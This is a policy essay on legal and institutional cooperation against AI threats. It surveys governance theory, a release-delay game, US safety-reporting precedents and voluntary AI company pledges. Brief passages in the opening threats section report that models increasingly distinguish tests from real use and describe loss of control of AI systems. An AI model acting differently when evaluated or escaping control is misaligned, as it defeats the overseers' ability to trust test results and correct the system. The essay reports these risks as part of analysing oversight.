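# Laws and institutions for multi-stakeholder cooperation against AI threats

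## Why AI threats need joint action and what law can add

Multi-stakeholder cooperation against AI threats means governments, AI companies, outside experts and affected people working together to prevent or contain severe harm from advanced AI. A stakeholder here is any party that can affect such a threat or be harmed by it. Most of the concern is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and the few companies that train them, known as frontier developers.

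Much of the cooperation so far is voluntary. Companies sign pledges and publish safety frameworks, which are written plans for assessing and reducing severe risks from their models. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts. A company can drop a voluntary plan when it becomes expensive, whereas a statute can require the company to share what it knows and give someone the authority to act on that information.

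### The threats and who can act on them

The first threat is misuse. General-purpose models can supply expert-level laboratory instructions and details about pathogens, and in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological or chemical weapons. Attackers are already using AI in cyberattacks. On 5 December 2026 the FBI warned that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October, as Skinner reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026). Earlier that week the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends US civilian networks, said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. The FBI did not identify the attackers or the US agencies they had targeted.

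Theft is a threat because a trained model is a file. Someone who copies its weights, the numbers that training produces, can run it anywhere. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that when developers publish a model's weights, nobody can recall the model, its safeguards are easier to remove, and people can use it where no one is monitoring. A stolen model would presumably have the same problems, and its developer might not know about the theft.

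Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The *International AI Safety Report*, which draws on evidence published before December 2025, judged that the systems of that time lacked the abilities for this but were improving at working autonomously. Models also distinguished tests from real use more often than before, which makes it harder to trust a clean test result.

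The last threat is the failure of critical infrastructure, whether an attacker causes it or a model malfunctions. Applications in healthcare, finance and other sectors now rely on a small number of models, so one fault can affect all of them at once.

Each party holds a different part of what a response would need:

| Stakeholder | Knows | Can do | Stands to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Training data, internal test results, models not yet released | Test, restrict, delay or withdraw a model | Market share, or the model itself to thieves |
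| Deployers, who build models into products | How people really use the system and where it fails | Limit permissions, keep logs, switch it off | Customers, and damages in court |
| Governments | Intelligence on attackers, reports from many sectors | Make binding rules, compel evidence, coordinate an emergency | Public safety, and ground to rival states |
| Infrastructure operators | The weak points of grids, hospitals and networks | Patch, isolate, fall back on manual control | The service they exist to provide |
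| Researchers and outside evaluators | Test methods | Check developers' claims, if they get access | That access, if their results are unwelcome |
| Civil society groups and workers | Effects on particular communities, problems inside a company | Publicize, litigate, bargain, blow the whistle | Rights and jobs |
| The public | Harm as it happens | Report it, vote | Health, money and safety, often without compensation |

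AI companies, outside scientists and governments differ widely in their resources, access and expertise. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so outside scientists cannot afford to repeat the work to check it. Leading companies also have internal systems more capable than anything they sell. Governments often lack staff who could interpret test results if they had them.

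The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), from an international body based in Beijing, argues that no single country or actor can easily cover the whole chain from spotting a risk to responding to an incident. It proposes assigning duties according to each party's actual control over models and their uses, access to information and capacity to respond. It also rates 24 countries on their preparedness, using public information up to August 2026. More than half had reasonably stable laws and ethical rules on AI, and more than half had a coordinating or regulatory body. Only about a quarter had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near-misses, meaning events that stopped short of an incident but created a foreseeable risk of one. The ratings are the writing group's own and the sample is small, but the pattern is what one would expect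 if governments find it easier to set up an office than to get parties to share information they have reasons to withhold.

### Collaborative governance

Political scientists have a name for arrangements that bring such parties together under public authority. Ansell and Gash, in *Collaborative Governance in Theory and Practice* (2008), gave the definition that much later work starts from, and it has six criteria:

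1. A public agency or institution initiates the forum.
2. The participants include non-state actors.
3. Those participants share directly in decisions, beyond giving their opinion.
4. The forum has a formal organization and meets as a group.
5. It aims for consensus, even if it does not always get there.
6. Its subject is public policy or public management.

They then reviewed 137 cases, in fields such as watershed management, community policing and public health. They planned to code the cases and analyze them statistically, but couldn't because the case studies used no common vocabulary and left out too much data. Instead, Ansell and Gash built a model from an initial batch of studies and revised it against three further batches. The cases all come from literature in English, and American cases and disputes over natural resources are heavily represented. A more serious limit is that very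 few of the studies measured whether policy got better. Most examined whether the parties negotiated in good faith, reached agreement and were satisfied with the process. Ansell and Gash say their review cannot settle whether collaboration works better than leaving decisions to an agency's experts or to a political fight.

The review identifies conditions under which parties collaborate or fail to. Interdependence matters most. Bitter opponents can work together if neither can get what it wants alone, while parties that trust each other may not bother if each can manage by itself. Collaboration suffers when a party can pursue its goals elsewhere, such as in a friendly court or legislature. In one Nevada dispute over a protected tortoise, talks succeeded after a court refused to throw out the animal's emergency listing as endangered, which closed off litigation as an alternative to negotiating.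 The threat of regulation or a lawsuit, which Ansell and Gash call the "shadow of the state", helps for the same reason. A history of antagonism hurts unless the parties depend heavily on one another or somebody spends time rebuilding trust. Skilled leadership helps, as do clear ground rules, broad inclusion, and small early successes that give people a reason to continue. A legal mandate can bring reluctant parties into the talks, but it can also hide their lack of commitment.

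AI meets these conditions only in part. Developers and governments need each other, since developers have the models and governments have the intelligence and the legal power. But a large developer has plenty of alternative venues, including lobbying and moving work to another jurisdiction. Time is a bigger problem. Ansell and Gash conclude that collaborative governance is probably a poor strategy where agencies must decide quickly, because consensus takes time and cannot be rushed. The best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, and a cyberattack can be over in hours. This suggests using collaboration to settle in advance who decides in an emergency and on what evidence, rather than to make decisions during one.

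The term is distinct from three related ones, including consultation, in which an agency asks for views and then decides. *Steering AI's Future* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), written for the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, distinguishes between informing, consulting and collaborating with stakeholders, and notes that under consultation the final decision usually stays with the body that asked. Advisory committees are a borderline case. Ansell and Gash would count one if its advice closely shapes the decision, but they observe that most are far removed from the actual decision.

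In co-regulation, the law sets goals and powers, and private parties write or check the detailed rules. The parties may never meet or deliberate as a group. For example, a developer takes part in co-regulation when it hires an approved auditor. Co-regulation can also involve group deliberation, as when an agency convenes companies and civil society groups to draft the detailed rules together.

In the multistakeholder model of internet governance, governments, companies and civil society each take part in their own role, and a private non-profit corporation, ICANN, coordinates the domain name system. Ansell and Gash's definition has a public agency convene the forum and allows it to keep ultimate authority, but the multistakeholder model does not require a public agency to do either. The model also has no settled rule for who counts as a stakeholder or who picks the representatives, and critics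 say this favors multinational companies.

Researchers use these terms more loosely than the distinctions imply. *What Is Collaborative Governance?*, a later review of influential articles, found that the concept was still diffuse and that researchers needed to use it much more precisely. Perset and colleagues, for instance, list an OECD working party made up mainly of national officials as an example of collaboration. Representatives of other groups also attend, and the working party's fit with the stricter definition would depend on how much they decide.

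### An illustrative example: delaying a risky release

Competition is one reason companies that all want to avoid a disaster might still need a law. A developer that holds a model back for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious rival, as the *International AI Safety Report* points out. A small game with invented numbers shows the structure of this problem.

Two developers, A and B, have each built a model that may be dangerous. Each chooses, without knowing the other's choice, whether to delay release for further testing.

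| | B delays | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A delays | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 2, B gets 10 |
| A releases | A gets 10, B gets 2 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

If A expects B to delay, A gets 8 by delaying and 10 by releasing. If A expects B to release, A gets 2 by delaying and 4 by releasing. Releasing is better by 2 either way, and B faces the same choice. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both release and get 4 each, although each would have gotten 8 if both had delayed.

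Now suppose the law imposes a penalty F for releasing without the tests, and a regulator detects the violation with probability q. The expected penalty is qF. If the rival delays, a developer gets 10 − qF by releasing and 8 by delaying. If the rival releases, the developer gets 4 − qF by releasing and 2 by delaying. In both cases, delaying is better once qF exceeds 2. The chance of getting caught therefore matters as much as the size of the fine. F has to exceed 4 if q is one half, but it has to exceed 20 if q is one tenth, which is twice what a developer earns by releasing alone.

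If the two developers agree to delay together, they can face antitrust claims, because they are competitors agreeing to hold back a product. Let c be the expected cost of those claims to each developer. Joint delay is then worth 8 − c to each, and each will keep to it only if 8 − c is at least 10 − qF, so qF must be at least 2 + c.

In the range in between, the stable outcome is that one developer releases and the other waits. With c = 1 and qF = 2.5, two developers that both delay get 7 each, but one that releases while the other delays gets 7.5, so joint delay is unstable. Once one has released, the other gets 2 by delaying and 1.5 by following, so it waits. A penalty that is too small relative to the antitrust risk therefore rewards whichever company is less careful.

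Some of what the game leaves out favors voluntary cooperation. If the same two developers face this choice repeatedly, each can threaten to respond to the other's first breach by releasing in every later round. Without any penalty or antitrust cost, a developer that breaches then earns 10 once and 4 in each later round, compared with 8 in every round if both keep delaying. Delaying is worthwhile as long as a developer values each round at least one third as much as the round before it. This is probably the best theoretical case for pledges, but it requires that each developer can see what the other is doing and that no single release is enough to win the whole market.

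The table has other omissions that suggest a role for law. It leaves out any third developer in a country where the penalty does not apply, who could release while A and B wait. It also counts only what the developers gain. If joint release gave them 9 each instead of 4, they would have no conflict to resolve and both would release, but the people harmed would be no better off. An agreement that solves the developers' problem may therefore not protect the public.

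### What a statute can add

Legislators have roughly six tools for changing this situation, and three of them act on one of the quantities in the example.

A regulator is more likely to learn of dangerous incidents if developers must report them whenever a system causes, or nearly causes, a defined kind of harm or loss of control, because it no longer has to discover everything itself. The reports are also useful to others, such as a hospital running the same model. However, the company holding the evidence also decides whether an event meets the definition, so the duty depends on penalties for failing to report and protection for employees who speak up.

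Delegating checks to private organizations also raises q, without the government having to hire every specialist. A statute can let a public authority approve independent verification organizations, which are private bodies that check whether a developer meets safety requirements. Whether this works depends heavily on who picks and pays the checker. A checker that relies on developers for its income has a reason to be lenient.

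Legal protection for sharing threat information lowers c. A safe harbor protects conduct that meets stated conditions, such as passing threat information to a competitor in good faith. If those conditions are loosely worded, the safe harbor could also protect an agreement unrelated to safety.

A fine deters a company only up to the amount it can pay, and it comes after the release, which is too late if the harm is large or the weights are already public. An authority that can block or suspend a model can prevent the release. This power carries a heavy responsibility, since the authority may have to decide in days and may stop something useful on weak evidence.

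In practice, much of the dispute is over which releases are risky, which the example assumed everyone agreed on. The two remaining tools address this disagreement. A duty to consult requires an agency to hear outside parties before it decides which releases are risky, but leaves the decision with the agency. A body with reserved seats gives those parties a share in the decision. US law has created such bodies elsewhere. The Workforce Investment Act of 1998, one of Ansell and Gash's examples, required states and localities that took federal workforce money to convene boards of public and private members to develop and oversee job-training policy. By naming the seats, a statute also settles who gets to take part, a question that internet governance left open.

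### Blurred accountability and unequal power

The main objection to joint action is that shared responsibility leaves nobody accountable. Responsibility for an AI system is already spread across the developer, the company that built an application on the model, the deployer and the user, and courts may struggle to trace a harm to any one design choice. A joint body spreads it further. If a board with industry members clears a model that later causes a disaster, the developer can blame the board, the agency can cite the consensus, and each member can say they had only one vote. Ansell and Gash describe the same shift more favorably, as stakeholders coming to "own" decisions that used to belong to the agency. Their definition allows the agency to keep the final say, and a statute could require that, with a named official signing the decision. This would preserve accountability but somewhat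 weaken the other members' commitment, since participants lose interest when they suspect that their role is ceremonial.

The second half of the objection is that shared forums favor whoever has the most resources. The extreme case is regulatory capture, in which the industry steers the body meant to govern it. Ansell and Gash write that stronger actors will tend to manipulate the process where others lack the organization, status or expertise to take part on equal terms. In Ontario, firms with informal access to senior officials undercut an attempt to make job-training and workplace-safety policy collaboratively. American environmental groups have long been wary of such forums because a large, scattered constituency is harder to organize than a handful of companies with money at stake. According to one study in Ansell and Gash's review, representation also gets harder as the affected people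 become more diffuse and the harm more distant. Both problems are unusually severe for AI, and the gap in technical knowledge is far larger than in a dispute over a river.

Ansell and Gash hold that unequal parties can still collaborate, but where important stakeholders cannot take part meaningfully, the process needs a deliberate strategy to empower and represent the weaker ones. For an AI body, this would presumably mean paying for civil society members' time and giving them technical staff and access to the same test results that developers see. But if the chair helps the weaker side, the stronger one may stop seeing the chair as an honest broker. Some scholars of regulation also worry that a group that gains influence through an agency's help will be co-opted by it.

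## Cooperation laws before AI

Five American arrangements from 1975 to 2015 show how some of these tools have worked outside AI. Only the last three are based on a statute that Congress wrote for the purpose.

| Arrangement | What prompted it | Legal basis | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System, 1975–76 | An airliner crash in 1974 | A program and regulation of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics |
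| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, 1979 | The Three Mile Island reactor accident | A private agreement, with a federal regulator behind it | Every US company that runs a nuclear power plant |
| Local emergency planning committees, 1986 | The Bhopal gas disaster in India | Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act | Officials, emergency services, media, community groups, chemical facilities |
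| Negotiated rulemaking, 1990 | Slow, adversarial rulemaking | Negotiated Rulemaking Act | An agency and the interests that a rule affects |
| Cyber threat sharing, 2015 | Companies' fear of legal liability | Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act | Companies, sector sharing centers, federal agencies |

### Aviation: reports to a body that cannot punish

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew descended too early on the approach to Dulles airport near Washington and narrowly missed the high ground. Six weeks later the crew of TWA Flight 514, whom the warning had not reached, made the same mistake and flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, United had shared its near miss only within the company. AOPA, a pilots' association, says instead that United had reported the incident and the FAA said it did not know what to do with the information.

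The FAA started a reporting program in May 1975 but recognized that pilots would not trust one run by the agency that could suspend their licenses. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* recounts that the FAA therefore asked NASA to serve as a third party. NASA has collected the reports since April 1976.

People who report get limited immunity. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent and the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days. The protection does not cover accidents, crimes, cases that reveal a lack of competence, or anyone the FAA has found in violation within the previous five years. A federal regulation, quoted in NASA (2016), also bars the FAA from using the reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes.

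Two analysts screen each report within five working days, and one may call the reporter for details. NASA then removes everything that identifies the reporter, returns the identification strip as proof of filing, and destroys the original report. If a report describes a hazard, analysts can send an anonymized alert to whoever can fix it. After a 2023 alert about confusing taxiway markings, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway.

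By the end of 2023 NASA had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 alerts, about one for every 278 reports. Intake had grown from roughly 400 reports a month at the start to 8,841. This growth is good evidence that people in aviation trust the system, but much weaker evidence about safety, since more reports can mean either more hazards or more willingness to report them. The best-known result is the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential activities during critical phases of flight. NBAA (2012), a business aviation group, reported that Linda Connell, then the system's director, credited the reports with that rule and said that the staff had never breached a reporter's confidentiality in 1 million reports.

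NASA has no authority to correct a hazard itself, and it is also limited by funding. Connell told InvestigateWest that funding had been flat since 1997 while the number of reports reached a record high, and that about ten part-time experts were reviewing them.

### Nuclear power: peer inspection backed by a regulator

In the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made a similar mistake with a similar valve 18 months earlier, but nobody had passed the lesson to the crew at Three Mile Island. A presidential commission urged the industry to set and police its own standards, and the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of the year.

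The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends teams, which include staff from other utilities, to inspect each plant about every two years and grade it. It also circulates lessons from equipment failures and operators' errors. Its reports are confidential. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withhold reports that INPO had given it voluntarily. The public therefore has to rely largely on the commission's own inspections.

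Unlike the bodies that police US securities brokers, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has no statutory power to discipline its members. Its influence comes partly from embarrassment, because chief executives learn how their plants compare with everyone else's. It also comes from the utilities' mutual insurer, which requires INPO membership and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. The regulator can shut a plant down. The political scientist Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), attributed the industry's cooperation to its shared fate, since another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public against every plant.

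Peer pressure was not always enough. INPO criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In March 1987 the regulator ordered the plant to close after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then publicly faulted the company's management, and the company's top executives left.

Emergency shutdowns at US reactors fell steeply during the 1980s and 1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the regulator also tightened its rules in that period, and utilities had a financial reason to keep their reactors running. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid had eaten most of the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The damage had developed over years, and both INPO and the regulator had missed it during their visits.

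### Chemical accidents: seats fixed by statute

A leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people in December 1984. Congress responded with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986, which requires each state to appoint a committee for every emergency planning district. Each committee must include representatives of elected officials, police, firefighters, health and hospital staff, local environmental and transportation personnel, the press, community groups, and the owners and operators of the facilities the law covers.

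Facilities must tell the committee which hazardous chemicals they hold and report significant releases. The committee uses this information to write an emergency plan that residents can read. Companies that do not report face penalties, but committee members have much less reason to carry out their duties because Congress gave them no operating budget.

A 1994 survey of 1,151 committees for the US Environmental Protection Agency found that a quarter complied strictly with the law and took many steps beyond it. Another 55% were highly or mostly compliant. The remaining 21% were inactive or defunct, and were disproportionately in rural and less populated counties. The results were better than critics had expected, but the survey measured compliance, not whether the plans worked in an accident.

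Dormant committees remained hard to count in later surveys. Starik, Adams and colleagues (2000) tried to reach all 4,145 committees known to the EPA and received 2,106 answers, even though they let inactive committees complete one page instead of eight. A committee that has stopped meeting may have nobody to answer its mail, so the survey, with a 51% response rate, probably overstates the share of committees that were active. More recently, the EPA has asked the state commissions which of their committees are active, so it doesn't have to rely on defunct committees to report on themselves.

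### Negotiated rulemaking: a test of consensus

US agencies normally publish a proposed rule, take comments and then issue a final version. In 1982 the lawyer Philip Harter proposed that affected parties first negotiate the draft face to face. The FAA tried this in 1983 with a rule on pilots' working hours, and the Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990 gave the method a clear legal basis.

An agency considering negotiated rulemaking must ask whether the rule affects a limited number of identifiable interests and whether a balanced committee is likely to agree within a fixed period. It then publishes the proposed membership, and people who think they lack a representative can apply to join. Committees normally have no more than 25 members, at least one of them from the agency. Agreement must be unanimous unless the committee decides otherwise, but it does not bind anyone. As the Congressional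 Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking* (2006) explains, the agency can decline to propose the draft, and members can oppose the rule they helped write. Any proposed rule still goes through the usual public comment period.

Supporters of negotiated rulemaking promised faster rules and fewer lawsuits. Coglianese tested both claims in *Assessing Consensus* (1997). He identified 67 negotiated rulemakings that agencies had announced by the end of 1996. Of these, 35 had produced final rules, 19 were pending and 13 had been abandoned. The 35 made up 0.07% of all final federal rules issued since 1983.

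Coglianese tested whether negotiation made rulemaking faster by looking at the EPA, which had used it most. An earlier study had found that four negotiated EPA rules took 2.1 years on average, compared with 3.0 years for the agency's more substantial rules generally. When Coglianese counted all 12 negotiated rules that the EPA had finished, the average rose to 2.8 years. Adding three unfinished ones, as if the EPA had issued them at the end of 1996, raised it to 3.1 years. He measured from the agency's announcement that it would negotiate, which left out earlier preparation and so made negotiation look faster.

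Officials and scholars had long repeated that 80% of EPA rules ended up in court, but the figure came from speeches and had no analysis behind it. Court records showed a rate of 26% for EPA rules issued from 1987 to 1991. Among significant rules under two major environmental statutes, opponents had challenged 77 of 220, or 35%. They had challenged six of the 12 negotiated rules, or 50%.

Twelve rules are a small sample, and the data do not show that negotiation provokes lawsuits. If each negotiated rule had the same 35% chance of a lawsuit as the other significant rules, six or more of the 12 would end up in court about one time in five. But if negotiation had cut the risk in half, six or more would end up in court only about 1% of the time. That is strong evidence against a large reduction, provided the rules were otherwise comparable.

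One of the six was a rule on cleaner gasoline that the press had presented as a success for negotiation. Within ten days of the rule's publication, the American Petroleum Institute, which had taken part in the talks, petitioned a court to review it. A trucking association that had no representative on the committee also petitioned, objecting to a provision that made its members liable for fuel that failed the standards. An agreement negotiated by a small group can leave out parties with the standing and money to sue.

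Defenders of negotiated rulemaking replied that Coglianese had measured the wrong things, and done it badly. Harter disputed how Coglianese timed the rules and compared the lawsuits, and argued that negotiation produced better rules anyway. In *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking*, Coglianese (2001) answered that Harter had no credible evidence that the rules were better. Coglianese had also found little sign that agencies chose unusually difficult rules for negotiation, which would have hidden its benefits. A third of the EPA's negotiated rules counted as major, compared with 29% in the earlier study's sample, and the Act steers agencies toward rules on which agreement is likely.

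In *Reg Neg Redux*, Schuck and Kochevar (2014) are sympathetic to negotiated rulemaking, which Schuck helped to originate, but concede that nobody has thoroughly refuted Coglianese's main findings. They put more weight on interviews by Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin, who found that participants in negotiated EPA rulemakings were more satisfied than those in ordinary ones, rated the scientific analysis more highly and learned more from each other. Participants in the negotiated rulemakings also spent nearly twice as much, relative to their resources. Coglianese objects that satisfying participants may not serve the wider public.

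Another objection was that negotiating rules with industry could let it capture the regulator. In 1996 Judge Richard Posner wrote that one official's promise to follow an industry consensus sounded like "an abdication of regulatory authority to the regulated". Schuck and Kochevar answer that public comment and judicial review still apply, so a negotiated rule should be no worse than any other. This seems right about the formal safeguards, but it assumes people outside the talks have the expertise to spot a bad bargain.

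Agencies have mostly stopped choosing negotiated rulemaking. They created 63 committees from 1991 to 1999 and 22 from 2000 to 2007. Schuck and Kochevar found 13 further announcements between December 2007 and April 2013, and a statute required 11 of them.

### Cybersecurity: protection for sharing

In 1998 President Clinton encouraged critical industries to set up information sharing and analysis centers, through which members such as banks could warn each other about attacks. Many companies were wary of sharing this information with competitors. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission acknowledged that some had held back because of legal advice, and said in a joint statement that antitrust law should not be a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity sharing.

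The statement described only how two federal agencies would enforce the law, so private plaintiffs could still sue, and so could states under their own laws. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, this is why Congress went further in the 2015 Act, which is the model for a bill on AI threats introduced in July 2026. Under the Act, companies do not violate antitrust law when they exchange threat information or help each other for cybersecurity purposes. The Act also shields them from lawsuits over sharing that follows its procedures, exempts the shared information from public-records requests and limits how regulators can use it. Before sharing, companies must remove personal information that they know is unrelated to the threat. Just Security suggests that the Act may not have changed what antitrust law allows very much, and that it mainly made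 companies more certain of what was allowed.

Information sharing could still decline after the law made its legal status clear. The Act led the Department of Homeland Security to set up an automated exchange for indicators of attacks, such as malicious internet addresses. The department's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of indicators shared through the exchange fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, after a major contributor stopped supplying them. This figure excludes what companies share privately or through their sector centers, and nobody has a good count of the total.

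The Act is temporary, and Congress has struggled to renew it. It has lapsed a handful of times in two years, as Matishak reported in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (2026). A stopgap keeps it in force until 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Business groups want a ten-year renewal, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, insists that any long-term version include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*). A company deciding whether to build a sharing program has to consider that its legal protection could disappear within days.

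### What carries over to AI

Aviation and nuclear power have the best records of the five, and their systems are similar. In both, the organization that collects sensitive information cannot punish anyone, but a separate regulator can. Participants also benefit directly, through immunity for pilots or cheaper insurance for utilities, and expert staff turn individual reports into warnings others can use. The chemical committees had a legal right to information but often lacked the means to use it. The 2015 Act removed one deterrent to sharing information but added little incentive to share it.

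*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) likewise draws on earlier industries and recommends reporting systems for harm from AI. But the comparison between AI and nuclear power has limits. INPO had a fixed membership of licensed operators, most of which had regional monopolies at the time and lost little by helping one another. Frontier developers are also few, but they compete directly, and a useful report about a safety failure may show competitors how the developer's model works. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the model can have thousands of operators.

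Pilots and reactor operators also knew reasonably well what a dangerous event looked like. A report about a stuck valve remained useful for years because other plants had the same valve. AI developers are still discovering how their models fail, and a lesson from one model may not apply to its replacement a few months later.

Speed may be the hardest difference to overcome. The 35 negotiated rules took an average of 2.3 years, and INPO inspects a plant about every two years. Even the relatively quick move from the 2014 antitrust statement to the 2015 Act took 20 months, long enough for several generations of AI models.

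## Pledges and institutes without a statute, from 2023

The White House met the chief executives of four leading AI developers in May 2023. Eleven weeks later, seven companies had signed a set of voluntary safety commitments, the first joint pledges by AI companies. Three more voluntary arrangements followed within a year.

| Arrangement | Companies | Main promises |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Seven at first, 16 by July 2024 | Test models before release, share information about risks, protect model weights |
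| Frontier Model Forum, July 2023 | Four founders, six members by the end of 2024 | Develop common safety practices and exchange information |
| Bletchley statement on testing, November 2023 | Most leading Western developers | Work with governments on testing models before and after release |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | 16 at first, later 20 | Publish a safety framework, and hold back a model if its risks stay too high |

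None of these arrangements includes a penalty. The US Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies for deceiving consumers, which might cover a broken public promise, but deception is hard to prove when the promise is vague.

### The White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first. Eight others, including IBM and Nvidia, joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. They made eight commitments:

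1. Have internal and outside testers probe models for dangerous abilities and flaws.
2. Share information about risks with governments and other companies.
3. Protect unreleased model weights from theft.
4. Reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities.
5. Help people recognize AI-generated audio and images.
6. Publish what models can do, where they fail and how people should use them.
7. Research risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy.
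8. Develop AI that helps with society's greatest challenges.

The July text applied only to models more powerful than anything then available, so a company could release any number of slightly weaker models without breaching it. In September the White House changed the threshold to each company's own most advanced model. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulation covered the same issues. But Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that nobody set up a way to monitor the commitments.

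Wang and colleagues did some of that monitoring themselves. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats, and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple scored lowest at 13%, although it had a year less than the first signatories to publish anything.

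Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average score for this commitment as both 17% and 22.9%, but only 17% fits its other results. With three indicators for each of the 16 companies, 48 points were possible. The five companies that scored above zero earned at most two points each, so the total was at most ten points, or 21%.

Rewards for reporting vulnerabilities came next, averaging 34%, with eight companies scoring zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and no company met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI. The best average, 92% for identifying AI-generated media, is misleading because half the companies made no audio or image models and mostly got the points automatically. Without that commitment, the overall average would fall below 50%.

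A low score does not prove that a company broke its commitments, because the companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight and have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. But at least one company had published evidence for every indicator on weight security, so some disclosure is evidently possible.

The scores also cannot show whether the pledges changed anything, because there is no comparable measurement from before July 2023. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September. Wang and colleagues suspect the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better.

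### Bletchley and Seoul

The British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. A smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading developers that governments should help test new models. The summit also commissioned the scientific review that became the *International AI Safety Report*.

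The companies made more specific promises at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. The 16 original signatories included Zhipu AI from China, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Samsung from South Korea, as well as the main American developers. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. The framework had to define the level at which the company would consider a severe risk intolerable and explain how the company would stay below that level. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not reduce the risk enough.

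*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of the resulting frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Most frameworks did not quantify the risk the company would tolerate or specify which capabilities would make it pause development. Without these details, an outsider can hardly tell whether a company has broken the most important Seoul promise.

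Breaches of the simpler promises were easier to see. xAI had only a draft framework ready for the Paris summit, then missed its own deadline for the final version, which it published in August 2025. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety documentation about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of violating the Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was honoring them. The press criticized both companies, but nobody had the authority to rule on either case.

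A company can also change its pledge. In April 2025 OpenAI added to its framework that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate, arguing that stopping would not help if others carried on. Both decisions are what one would expect from the release game described earlier.

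### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry association, in the same month as the White House commitments. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum's technical reports are partly meant to help companies write and apply the frameworks they promised in Seoul.

In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, such as a technique for getting around a model's safeguards; threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The arrangement resembles the sector centers for cyber threats, although worries about antitrust law limit what members feel able to exchange.

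The more obvious limit is membership, which is open only to companies that build frontier models and show a commitment to safety. At the end of 2024, neither xAI nor any Chinese developer belonged to the Forum. A hospital that runs a vulnerable model has no right to the warnings members share. The member companies also fund the Forum, whereas American pilots send their reports to NASA, which has no commercial interest in them. Because the exchanges are confidential, outsiders cannot tell how many warnings members have shared or whether anyone acted on them.

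The Forum's six members took the top six places in the ranking by Wang and colleagues, averaging 74% against 41% for the other ten companies. Membership helped a company earn a point for belonging to a body that shares information on risks, but that point added only 3 percentage points. Most of the gap probably reflects the kind of company that joins, as the members are large developers with safety teams and much public attention.

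### The government test institutes

Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit. Neither institute has a statutory right to inspect a model. In 2025, the British institute became the AI Security Institute and the US one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026, the US institute had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

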